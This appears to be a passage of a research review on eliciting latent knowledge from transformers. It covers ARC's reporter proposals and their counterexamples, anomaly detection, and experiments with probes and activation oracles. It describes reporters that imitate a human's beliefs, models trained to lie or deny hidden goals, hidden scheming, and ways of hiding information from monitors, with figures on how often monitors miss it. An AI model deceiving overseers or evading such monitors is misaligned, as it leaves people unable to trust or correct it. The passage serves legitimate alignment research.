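The difficulty of translation therefore affects most of these counterexamples, and it depends on how a trained network organises what it knows. Christiano and colleagues thought it unlikely that an AI would differ from us mainly in its basic physics. They were much more worried about "messy" mismatches, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of ours and perhaps not recognisable as concepts at all. For example, an AI might mix its beliefs about the world with rules about how to think. They noted that researchers could recognise some computations inside large language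 models but could not recognise many others.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes more specifically what such a mess could look like. In a fractured entangled representation, a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different situations, and these mechanisms interfere with things they should not affect. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts apart.

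In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues compare two small networks that draw the same skull by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the first network by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, and Kumar and colleagues trained the second by gradient descent to reproduce its picture. The two pictures look identical. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers, different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth, and changing one weight can open the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides of the skull don't become symmetric until the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture.

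One objection is that the trained network might look just as tidy after a rotation. If so, it would be distributed but not complicated, and a translator could read it easily. Kumar and colleagues reply that the units contain fine patterns that look nothing like a skull, and that the disorder remained when they looked along other axes or changed the weights in random directions. The network's representation of the skull therefore seems to be complicated as well as distributed. They also suggest that superposition in large models is probably a result of fracture. That doesn't follow, because the toy models of Elhage and colleagues developed superposition while storing simple, independent features.

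The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, which could mean that it had either a single way of adding or more special cases. Kumar and colleagues also cite research on two other models. A transformer trained on the board game Othello tracked the board using many narrow rules about particular squares, and a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule for numbers near 40 and 50. These examples show some fracture, but none shows that a concept takes longer to describe than a model of a human.

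Two networks can give the same outputs on all the data and still respond differently to interventions, as *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out, so behaviour alone can't settle the question. A simple task also doesn't guarantee a simple network. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained small models to return their input unchanged and found that gradient descent often produced a solution in which each layer changed the input a lot. In one setting, this happened even with a penalty that favoured leaving the input unchanged.

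More optimistically, *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) proves that two deep linear networks trained on differently transformed versions of the same data learn the same representation, apart from rotation and scaling. These differences would make a translation only slightly harder. But a linear network applies the same operation to every input, so the theorem doesn't cover the kind of fracture that matters most here, where a network has separate mechanisms for separate cases.

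Gradient descent can also produce tidier networks if training includes an extra penalty. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalised the first when its activations were hard to compress. Networks trained this way to draw a butterfly had much more regular units. The penalty also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97, a task where networks usually memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the penalty and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the transformer learned to solve new examples in less than a tenth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone. These are small tasks with exact regularities, and nobody knows whether the method would make a predictor of real video easier to translate.

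Fracture would make the direct translator larger, but judging from the table, it would probably have to be extreme to make the translator larger than the human simulator. At 4,097 numbers per fragment, the translator could read about 244,000 separate representations of a missing diamond before it exceeded the size of a billion-parameter human model. If weight sharing reduced the human simulator to 17 million numbers, the limit would be about 4,100.

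A much smaller amount of fracture could still be a problem, because the training labels cover only thefts that people can follow. Suppose the predictor has one mechanism for thefts in which someone walks out with the diamond and another for thefts that exploit the electronics. A translator trained on the first kind learns nothing about how to read the second, and penalizing its size or computation time would not teach it. The human simulator would also fail on the electronic thefts, but rejecting it would not be enough to produce an honest reporter.

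In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compared networks built by hand to compute |x| using its symmetry with networks that had learned the function from examples. They repeatedly retrained both on a slightly different slope and then on the original one, using only positive values of x. The hand-built networks kept their accuracy on negative values much better because they used a single mechanism for both sides, so changing the slope for positive values also changed it for negative ones.

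Lehman and Stanley add that several equally good unified representations usually fit the same data. For example, |x| matches one period of a triangular wave between −1 and 1, and the two functions differ only outside that range. A predictor could likewise have a single variable that matches "the diamond is gone" in every episode people can label but differs from it in thefts they can't follow.

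## Which proposals depend on the layout of the predictor's variables?

Some of ARC's proposals judge a reporter by how it uses the predictor's internal state: which values it reads, how closely it fits one particular predictor, and why its answers agree with each other. Readers of the report and entrants to ARC's contest suggested more of this kind. A transformer's lack of nodes matters more for these proposals, because several of their training methods refer to nodes.

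### Penalising downstream variables

In the Bayes-net picture, the predictor fills in its nodes in some order, ending with the forecast video. The direct translator can read the nodes for the diamond as soon as they are filled in, while the human simulator needs the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest letting the reporter choose which values it reads and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them.

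Their precise version uses the autoencoder, which samples its latent state z one number at a time:

zᵢ = fᵢ(z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, εᵢ)

Here εᵢ is random noise. The reporter receives the noise, the first part of the video and the actions, but not z, and training penalises its computing time. To get a late variable, it has to recompute the earlier ones that lead to it. Suppose computing G (the diamond is gone) takes one unit of computation, T (someone has tampered with the camera) takes another, and generating the video takes 1,000. The direct translator uses 1 unit to answer a question about the diamond. The human simulator uses 1,002 units to produce the video, plus whatever it takes to carry out the human's inference.

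The breaker's counterexample is a careful robber who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the human is certain to think the diamond is safe, though the robber may still not steal it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or the human will think it is. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the reporter may learn it, and it will then say "safe" when the robber steals the diamond.

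This counterexample applies to any predictor that needs less computation to predict what the human will believe than to predict what will happen, even if the predictor doesn't have a separate node for each fact.

The penalty has to change for a transformer because a forward pass is deterministic. Randomness enters only when the model samples an output token, so it determines parts of the video rather than facts about the vault. A sampled z describes one world, in which the diamond either is or isn't gone, whereas a transformer that hasn't yet generated the video may represent only the probability that it is gone.

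Depth is an obvious substitute. Christiano and colleagues compare their penalty to attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the ones attached to earlier layers. Suppose a 32-layer model generates a 1,000-token episode, and "the diamond is gone" first becomes readable at layer 12 of the 200th position. Reaching that point takes 199 passes through all 32 layers and 12 layers of another pass, or 6,380 layer computations. A human simulator that reads the whole video first needs about 32,000. Most of this difference comes from position in the sequence, since the difference at any one position is only 20 layers.

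A layer's depth reflects how much the network has computed, which need not match the order of events. A model might compute by layer 5 that plans of a certain kind leave a clean video, and infer the theft only at layer 20. A preference for early layers would then favour the human simulator. Later layers can also cancel or move what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Some beliefs may be readable only from several layers together, as in one of the small transformers trained by Shai and colleagues.

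The penalty even has the opposite of its intended effect if the transformer takes the finished video as input, because the reporter can then read the video before the first layer and incur almost no penalty. To avoid this, the builder would have to question the reporter before the model generates the video, when the model's prediction may still be uncertain. With that change, the penalty can be based on depth and position, but it still fails against the careful robber.

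### Penalising reporters that fit many predictors

A direct translator maps particular nodes in the predictor to their meanings. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, and it would give nonsensical answers if attached to a predictor with different nodes in those positions. A human simulator needs only the nodes for the actions and the video, so it works with many more predictors. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. If a reporter gave sensible answers with only eight of the possible 1,000-bit predictors, log₂ 8 = 3 more bits would be enough to identify the right one.

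Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the pseudocode estimates how much simpler a predictor could be and still suit the reporter. Let θ be the real predictor's weights. Gradient descent starts from θ and searches for weights θ′ that minimise

L(θ) = implausibility of the reporter's answers + sum of squared weights

The penalty is then

L(θ) − L(θ′) + sum of the reporter's squared weights

The difference is large if a much simpler predictor would have worked just as well for the reporter. The plausibility check must be strict, because otherwise the search will settle on a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens. Christiano and colleagues think the check would have to cover conditional probabilities as well as single answers.

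In a transformer, the dictionary depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. If someone rotates the residual stream without changing the forecasts, a translator that computes w·h + b will give wrong answers, because w still points in the old direction. The number of predictors a reporter works on therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates, which is unrelated to what the predictor knows.

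A bad reporter could benefit from this. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 8,386,560 independent angles, and a translator that reads one direction restricts only 4,095 of them. A human simulator that decodes the whole video from the residual stream might read thousands of directions and restrict nearly all of the angles. Counting restricted angles would make it look far more specific than the direct translator. ARC's pseudocode avoids this problem because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the search can find a simple predictor in whatever orientation the reporter requires without increasing that sum.

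ARC's own counterexample is a reporter that memorises the predictor. It behaves like a human simulator if the predictor is the one it memorised and answers nonsensically otherwise. Memorising takes few parameters if the predictor has a short description. For example, a model of low-level physics might have an enormous number of nodes but only a few laws.

Memorising a transformer with billions of weights would take billions of numbers. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that some networks have a short description in principle. The game-playing network AlphaZero, for example, is determined by the rules of some games, a learning algorithm and a random seed. But a reporter would have to repeat the training to recover the weights, and a penalty on computing time would rule that out. This proposal therefore seems stronger for a transformer than for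 ARC's physics model, provided the builder uses the pseudocode and not the count.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest compressing the reporter. Instead of specifying which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, the reporter could describe diamonds as rare, hard and sparkly, and search for the function of the predictor's state that fits. For a transformer, the search might cover all single directions in the activations. But the candidates have to exclude the human simulator, and a direction for "a human would see a diamond" could fit the same description.

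### Asking why a reporter is consistent

In 2021, ARC was most excited about looking for the reason a reporter's answers agree with one another. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room at 10 minutes to still be there at 11 minutes. The direct translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor's own computation links the two facts, while the human simulator's answers fit it because it searches for a story that a human would find consistent.

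Christiano and colleagues illustrate a good reason with two neurons joined by a large weight, one for "diamond in the room at 10 minutes" and one for "diamond in the room at 11 minutes". Anyone can check the weight without running the model on thousands of videos, but they may also need to check how the neurons usually behave.

In a distributed code, there may be no large weight to find. Let d₁₀ and d₁₁ be the directions for the two facts, each of length 1 and spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates. A matrix that links them with strength 5 is

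W = 5 d₁₁d₁₀ᵀ

Each of the 16.8 million entries in W has a size of only 5/4,096, or about 0.001. A researcher can see the link only by finding both directions and computing the product d₁₁ᵀWd₁₀ = 5. Even then, some of the apparent strength may come from features that happen to overlap. If the two facts are at different token positions, attention has to carry the information between them, and how much it carries depends on the input.

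ARC suggested that training could favour reporters with simple reasons, or with reasons that depend on the predictor more than on the reporter. A more principled idea is to treat "the reporter matches up the two models correctly" as a hypothesis. If its prior probability were one in a million, the reason would have to be at least about a million times more likely under that hypothesis than for a random reporter. Nobody had a definition of "reason" precise enough to compute this ratio.

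### Routing the AI's thinking through a human model

One outside proposal makes honest translation useful to the predictor. The AI has n steps to make its forecast and must do a fraction p of its thinking in a simulated human's Bayes net:

1. The AI thinks for n(1 − p)/2 steps.
2. An encoder writes the AI's state into the human net, which thinks for pn steps.
3. A decoder passes the result back to the AI, which thinks for the remaining n(1 − p)/2 steps.
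4. The encoder writes the final state into the human net again, and a reporter reads the answer there.

With n = 90 and p = 1/3, each stretch of thinking lasts 30 steps. If the encoder gave the human net only what a human would believe after watching the video, the net would repeat work the AI had already done and waste a third of the time. Training also varies p and when the handover happens, so that the encoder can't easily tell whether the human net is about to think or to answer a question.

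The proposal's author accepted a counterexample. The encoder could work out what extra, imaginary cameras would show and feed those pictures to the human net. The pictures would improve the net's inferences and lead to correct answers in training, but a sufficiently clever theft would look normal on the imaginary cameras too. The Alignment Research Center gives a stranger example in its reply to similar contest entries. The predictor could describe a world in which a computer in the corner is running a calculation the predictor needs. The human model would do the calculation to predict what happens next, and its beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

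Neither counterexample requires the predictor to have nodes. The proposal requires nodes only in a perfect simulation of the person who labels the data, where the encoder must set the variables. A transformer predictor would need a learned map from its activations to those variables and a substitute for thinking steps, such as layers or generated tokens.

Another reader suggested changing the predictor to give it concepts humans share. An extra term in the loss would reward an AI if researchers could easily understand its internals, so one with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score well. ARC replied that the most efficient predictor might use alien concepts, in which case whoever trained without the extra term would have the better model. Changing the reporter takes much less compute. If training the reporter takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor, doubling it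 adds only another 10% of the predictor's compute. ARC also warned that, with a poorly chosen term, the model could develop neurons that look interesting but do nothing.

Superposition makes the first reply more concrete, because a network that must give each concept its own unit can store fewer concepts than a network of the same width that uses superposition. The proposal is also stricter than necessary, since a reporter can read information about the diamond from a direction in the activations even if no single neuron represents it.

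### Contest entries that read the latent state

Some contest entries proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, and ARC replied that a bad reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed. In the three-variable vault, a human who sees a diamond on the video thinks there is a 1% chance that it's gone. A bad reporter could compute an arbitrary weighted sum of the activations, keep only the fractional part, and answer "gone" whenever that is less than 0.01. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state and always be believable, but they would have nothing to do with the diamond.

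This trick is easy in a transformer, where any arbitrary direction will supply a number. It adds about 4,096 weights to the human simulator.

A better version rewards answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's activations. Honest answers might help more than an arbitrary seed, which is hard to decode. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words or, if training removes that freedom, in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Another weakness, for a transformer, is that the reward favours whatever accounts for most of the variation in the activations, and a missing diamond may account for very little of it.

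Another entry proposes enforcing continuity by penalising the reporter in training when its answers differ a lot between predictor states that are close. Suppose a robber puts up a false screen in front of the camera, taking 1 second in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on until the whole movement fits between two frames. The human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "safe", while the direct translator's answers hardly change. ARC replies that a predictor might store sentences, and adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but has a large effect on its meaning.

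Rotating a transformer's vectors doesn't change the distances between them, so rotation doesn't affect this proposal. Superposition can still make the distances misleading. In the two-dimensional code for the vault, the hidden theft is represented by the zero vector and each of the other three worlds by a vector of length 1. The hidden theft is therefore as close to the world where nothing has happened as to an obvious theft.

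Some entries limited how many activations the reporter could read, on the idea that a few might show whether the diamond was there but not reveal the whole video. ARC points out that a predictor might keep a list of claims and store each one wherever there was room, so no fixed set of activations would always contain the answer. In a transformer, even a fact with a fixed direction can involve all 4,096 coordinates, so the limit should apply to the number of directions the reporter reads. Hiding a random half of the coordinates would remove only about half the signal along an evenly spread direction and would therefore do little to separate the two reporters.

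Finally, a reporter could be used to define interventions on the predictor. During training, we would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "gone", run the rest of the predictor, and ask a human whether the new answers are consistent with each other. A bad reporter could check one part of the state for signs of tampering, decode the change as a message, and describe what a human would expect in the world the message specifies. If "smallest" means the fewest changed coordinates, rotating the state also alters which change is smallest. Measuring the change by its Euclidean length removes that dependence, but a bad reporter could still use the coded message.

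### Mechanistic anomaly detection

By November 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had shifted almost entirely to studying the reasons for a predictor's forecasts. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a method that might not need a translation. The method starts from episodes in which the diamond looks safe because it is safe, and finds an explanation of why the predictor forecasts that picture. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new episode, the method checks whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the original explanation, that light is bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms, no longer applies.

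ARC illustrates the method with three reasons the diamond might look safe: nobody tries to steal it, a defence stops the robber, or someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose these account for 95%, 4.9% and 0.1% of the safe-looking forecasts in training. The people running the vault don't know which reasons are bad, but are confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.5%. Any set of reasons that covers more than 99.5% of the forecasts could be the complete set of good ones. Two sets qualify: the first two reasons, and all three.

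If the new plan relies on tampering, the first set doesn't explain the forecast, so the method flags the plan. If it relies on a defence, both sets explain the forecast and the plan passes.

The method fails if robberies are too rare in training. If defences and tampering each make up 0.05% of episodes, "no attempt" covers the other 99.9%, and the method flags a successful defence as readily as a fake video. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. When there is no attempt or the defence succeeds, the diamond is safe, which makes both sensors look right. A thief who tampers has to fool the sensors by another route. The method would therefore look for the point where the causes of the two readings first meet, and check whether the new episode passes through it.

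This small case still has labelled causes. ARC wants to do without them in a network by using heuristic explanations, which estimate the network's behaviour from its weights without proving the estimate correct. One kind tracks the mean m and covariance C of the activations through the layers. Multiplying by a matrix W changes them to Wm and WCWᵀ, and an approximate formula updates them at the nonlinear step. For example, if a unit's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Cumulant propagation extends this to statistics that describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

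Such a calculation doesn't require anyone to identify which direction means "diamond", and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the result. But anomaly detection also has to divide the explanation into parts, to check whether the good parts cover a new episode. ARC says this depends crucially on the parts behaving like terms in a sum. If a partial explanation could accept or reject episodes one by one, the test would no longer distinguish tampering from anything else. The method therefore still needs a sensible way to divide up the predictor's computation.

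ARC has also considered detecting tampering by its fragility. Leaving out half of a tampering plan might fool one camera and not the other, whereas leaving out half of a defence would lose the diamond. A plan with only ten actions has 1,024 subsets, though a clever search might not need to check them all. The test could also miss a plan to hire someone else to do the tampering. And it could wrongly flag an AI protecting the cameras from a robber, because half of that defence would leave half the cameras exposed.

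### Results up to 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) didn't find a working definition of a "normal reason" and moved to the narrower problem of estimating how often a network produces rare outputs. Its first empirical paper studied this problem in transformers. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that use the model's internals did better than naive sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

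The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowing a system's structure can help estimate the chance of a rare event. Suppose a disaster happens when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure but not the chances can estimate the chance of disaster, 10⁻¹⁸, from about three million samples, while seeing a disaster would take around 10¹⁸ samples. ARC doesn't expect people to understand explanations of a network's structure in general. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard to read, as long as an algorithm can use it.

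ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it does not rely on unseen cases resembling those already seen. This demanding rule suits a problem in which reporters look honest on every episode people can check.

The clearest success so far is Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They used cumulant propagation to estimate the average output of particular networks with random weights, without running any sample inputs through them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their methods beat sampling for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. They also proved that, for very wide networks of fixed depth and sufficiently precise estimates, the reduction in computation is proportional to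 the width, though the proof assumes polynomial activation functions.

These networks are untrained, so they contain no fact about a diamond to explain. For trained networks, the method would need information about the structure that training has added. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, because a finished network could in principle be so scrambled that nobody could recover its workings from the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View*, an ARC researcher's personal account from 2026, says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice. It also says that anomaly detection is mostly set aside for now, and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

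Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

An explanation of limited size has to leave out most of a network's behaviour, and this difficulty bears directly on the vault. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, asks how a search would reliably include a model's hidden scheming, which might make no difference to its performance in training, while leaving out countless other things that also make no difference. Someone who has since rejoined ARC replied that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than a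 year earlier, but that Matolcsi might not find them more comforting.

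## What have reporters trained on real transformers shown?

The direct translator and the human simulator do equally well in training, so telling them apart requires cases where the experimenter knows the right answer but didn't use it to train the reporter. Researchers have created such cases by getting language models to give wrong answers, keep secrets or play a role, and then training a separate reporter to read the models' activations.

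### Right answers for Alice, wrong answers for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Another task is to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second contains a word such as "not". They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models.

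They then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A direction for "the statement is true" and one for "the model is about to call the statement true" both fit the training labels, and only Bob's prompts distinguish them. A probe that follows the model's output differs slightly from ARC's human simulator, which predicts what a human would believe. But like the simulator, it fits the training labels as well as an honest probe does, because the two give the same answers on the training data.

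Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe was nearly as accurate as at the best layer, when tested on the kind of data it was trained on. This is similar to ARC's proposed penalty on downstream variables, and it probably helped here because the models compute whether a statement is true before they compute what Bob would say.

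In the hardest test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53 and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

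These results support a builder's hope that translation is simple. A single direction, fitted to at most 4,000 examples, was enough to read whether a statement was true, and much the same direction worked for both characters. But the models had learned the facts long before the brief fine-tuning that taught them Bob's mistakes. A predictor that had learned to mislead from the start might not represent the truth in a form that is so easy to read.

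When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with correct labels, it scored 0.862 at the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. So the truth was still readable there, and the reporter trained on Alice's prompts failed because her labels weren't enough to pick out the right direction.

They also tried a simple anomaly detector, which used the probe scores from all layers on Alice's easy questions as a baseline and flagged any new question with unusual scores. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. On three datasets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, supervised versions scored only 0.73 to 0.90, which suggests that the detector was responding to the change in behaviour and not just the name. Unlike the method ARC wanted, it includes no explanation of why the model gives an answer. It would also flag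 an honest answer reached in an unfamiliar way.

### Assembling facts from parts

Unlike the quirky-model probes, which output a single score, the reporter in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) outputs a list of statements. Of the work covered here, it comes closest to reading off the nodes of a Bayes net. Each text describes two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The reporter has to recover all six facts, such as "Greg lives in Peru", from the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model.

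One set of linear probes finds which names, countries, jobs and foods the text mentions. These probes can't tell who lives where, because the same direction stands for Peru whoever lives there. The model has to bind each country to a person, and Feng and colleagues found that it does so in a subspace of about 50 of its 5,120 dimensions. They compare two activation vectors by

d(a, b) = aᵀ U S² Uᵀ b

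where the columns of U span the binding subspace and S weights its directions. Each country, job or food goes to the person whose name gives the highest value of d.

Feng and colleagues checked the subspace by swapping its contents between two names. The model then answered questions as if the two people had exchanged countries. The swap also worked with a third person, though they had found the subspace using texts about only two. Distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from the desired outputs of swaps, found a subspace that worked for swapping the first two people but not the second and third. When they used that method's 50-dimensional subspace in their reporter, the share of texts for which the reporter got all six facts right fell from 97% to zero.

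The next table gives that share for the full reporter and for the model itself when asked directly. The probes were trained only on simple template sentences.

| Text | Reporter | Model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 40% |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer them wrongly | 9% | 0% |

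Getting all six facts right is a strict test. A second score gives partial credit by dividing the number of facts in both the reporter's list and the correct list by the number in either. If the reporter swaps the two people's countries and gets everything else right, it scores 4/8, or 0.5. On the Spanish stories, the reporter averaged 0.78, the same as the model. After the model had learned to lie about those stories, the model's own answers scored zero, but the reporter still averaged 0.68.

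This is good evidence that a transformer can store something like a table of separate facts in shared dimensions, and that a reporter can read it even when the model's output is false. The binding vectors resemble the tags that Wattenberg and Viégas described, which link an object to its properties and have no meaning of their own. But Feng and colleagues supplied the list of possible names and values in advance. Every fact was also stated in the text, so a reporter that only recovered the text would have succeeded. In the vault, no input states that the diamond is gone, so the reporter has to find something the predictor inferred.

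The table may also contain false entries. When a text described someone whose gender went against the stereotype for their job, the model sometimes bound the job to the wrong gender. Because the error was already in the binding, the reporter inherited part of the bias, as a direct translator should, though it was less biased than the model's answers.

A transformer may not store facts that change over time as a table. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about seven boxes, each with up to three objects, and operations that changed their contents. Probes on the final token of Llama 3.1 70B didn't find a consistent record of what was in every box. The model might store the contents at earlier tokens and work out the answer only when a question requires it. If so, a reporter that looks for a complete list of nodes in one vector would find nothing, even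 though the model could answer.

### Activation oracles

A probe has to be trained again for each new question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer, the activation vectors v from the other model are added to the oracle's own vectors h at those placeholders:

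h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

The formula gives v the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. This could matter if length carries information. In the two-dimensional code for the vault, the zero vector represented the hidden theft. The formula cannot be applied to that vector because it has no direction.

The training data contained about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about hidden instructions that a model had received, and in others it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. In most, it had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. These prediction examples need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

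Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on secrets that appear nowhere in the text. Some of the models tested came from a line of work that began with *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The first model in that work plays the word game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word but never saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. With models that secretly followed encoded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It was best or tied for best on three of four auditing tasks.

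The oracle had never seen activations from models with secrets, so it generalized to them, and its answers can't have come from the text alone. But a secret trained into a model may shift its activations in much the same direction on every input. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that oracles are very good at detecting such shifts. An oracle detected a slight nudge towards talking like a pirate before the change was visible in the model's text. A conclusion about one particular theft would be harder to detect because it appears in only one episode.

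### Answers inferred from the text

An oracle trained to predict neighbouring words can pass many tests by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from that text as any language model would, with little use of what the model inferred. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. It has the same structure as ARC's human simulator, with a language model's inference in place of a human's. The oracle needs almost nothing extra to make this inference because it starts as a copy of a model that can already do so, which means ARC's worry about weight sharing has come up in practice.

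To test for text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They then had the model process a neutral phrase that was identical in both conditions, though the model's state could differ. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. When nothing was missing, it still reported missing information 59% of the time.

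In another test, researchers changed the mistake that had led a model to reconsider its reasoning, without changing the words whose activations the oracle read. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before those words. With models trained to deny politically sensitive facts, the oracle did at least as well without activations as with them, because it had already learned the facts itself.

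Not all of these failures show that an oracle missed information in the model's activations. In the puzzle test, a neutral phrase such as "No, because it's a" may carry no information about whether the puzzle is complete. Another test asked which number the model was about to output, and the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem, even for 1 + 1. The model had certainly computed the answer by the time it wrote it, but the oracle was reading activations from halfway through the layers, where the answer might not have been ready. A probe on the same activations would help show whether they contained the information. Jakkli and colleagues trained such a probe for sycophancy, where a model adopts the user's opinion, and it scored 0.77 against the oracle's 0.60. That comparison favors the probe, because they tested it on its own training data.

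### Better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to make text inversion less useful. They split a model's written reasoning in two and asked questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first. They also gave the oracle the activations from five neighbouring layers, used text the model had written, and injected the activations more strongly. The score on their benchmark, where zero is chance, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. Performance also improved on a test that uses the same words in different contexts, so the new oracles depend less on the words alone.

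Some of the earlier failures were due to poor calibration. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always said "No". But the probability it gave to "Yes" tended to be higher when the answer was yes, and its AUROC was 0.83. Calibration can't explain the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues found, because that score also doesn't depend on the cut-off.

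Reading more token positions also helped. When asked why a model was about to backtrack, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token alone and 2.10 from the last 50. The second score was higher than that of a model that could read the whole text. Invented details became rarer roughly in proportion to the number of positions. The relevant information was apparently spread over many tokens, so a reporter built to find one node in one place would have missed most of it.

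On narrow tasks, however, Bauer and colleagues trained oracles that matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The facts these tasks test may be stored along single directions, leaving nothing for a more powerful reader to add, or oracles may not yet be good enough to find what the probes miss. They also once trained a model that was given the text but no activations. It did about as well as the oracle, though they were too unsure of this result to treat it as strong evidence.

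A later test, described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), used an oracle from the research organisation Transluce on eight models that had learned to deny their hidden goals. The oracle distinguished these lies from honest denials of goals the models didn't have, with an AUROC ranging from 0.80 to 1.00. But a monitor's usefulness depends on how many lies it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. With false alarms on 2% of honest answers, the oracle caught between 13% and 99% of the lies from seven of the models and only 18 of 282, or 6%, from the other.

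Training an oracle on the model it will inspect can cause problems of its own. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained on the activations of models with a secret word could develop blind spots for particular concepts, when one might have expected them to become specialists. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second, honest persona inside the model, with direct access to the model's state. Because the persona would share nearly all its weights with the model, whatever stops the model from telling the truth might also affect the persona.

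### Describing activations without labels

All these reporters learn from examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of that dependence. One language model describes an activation vector h in words, z, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training reduces

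loss = average of |h − rebuilt(z)|²

This is close to the ARC contest entry that rewarded a reporter for helping a second AI guess the predictor's activations. After both models first learn from summaries of text, the descriptions let the second model recover 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises that share to 60–80%.

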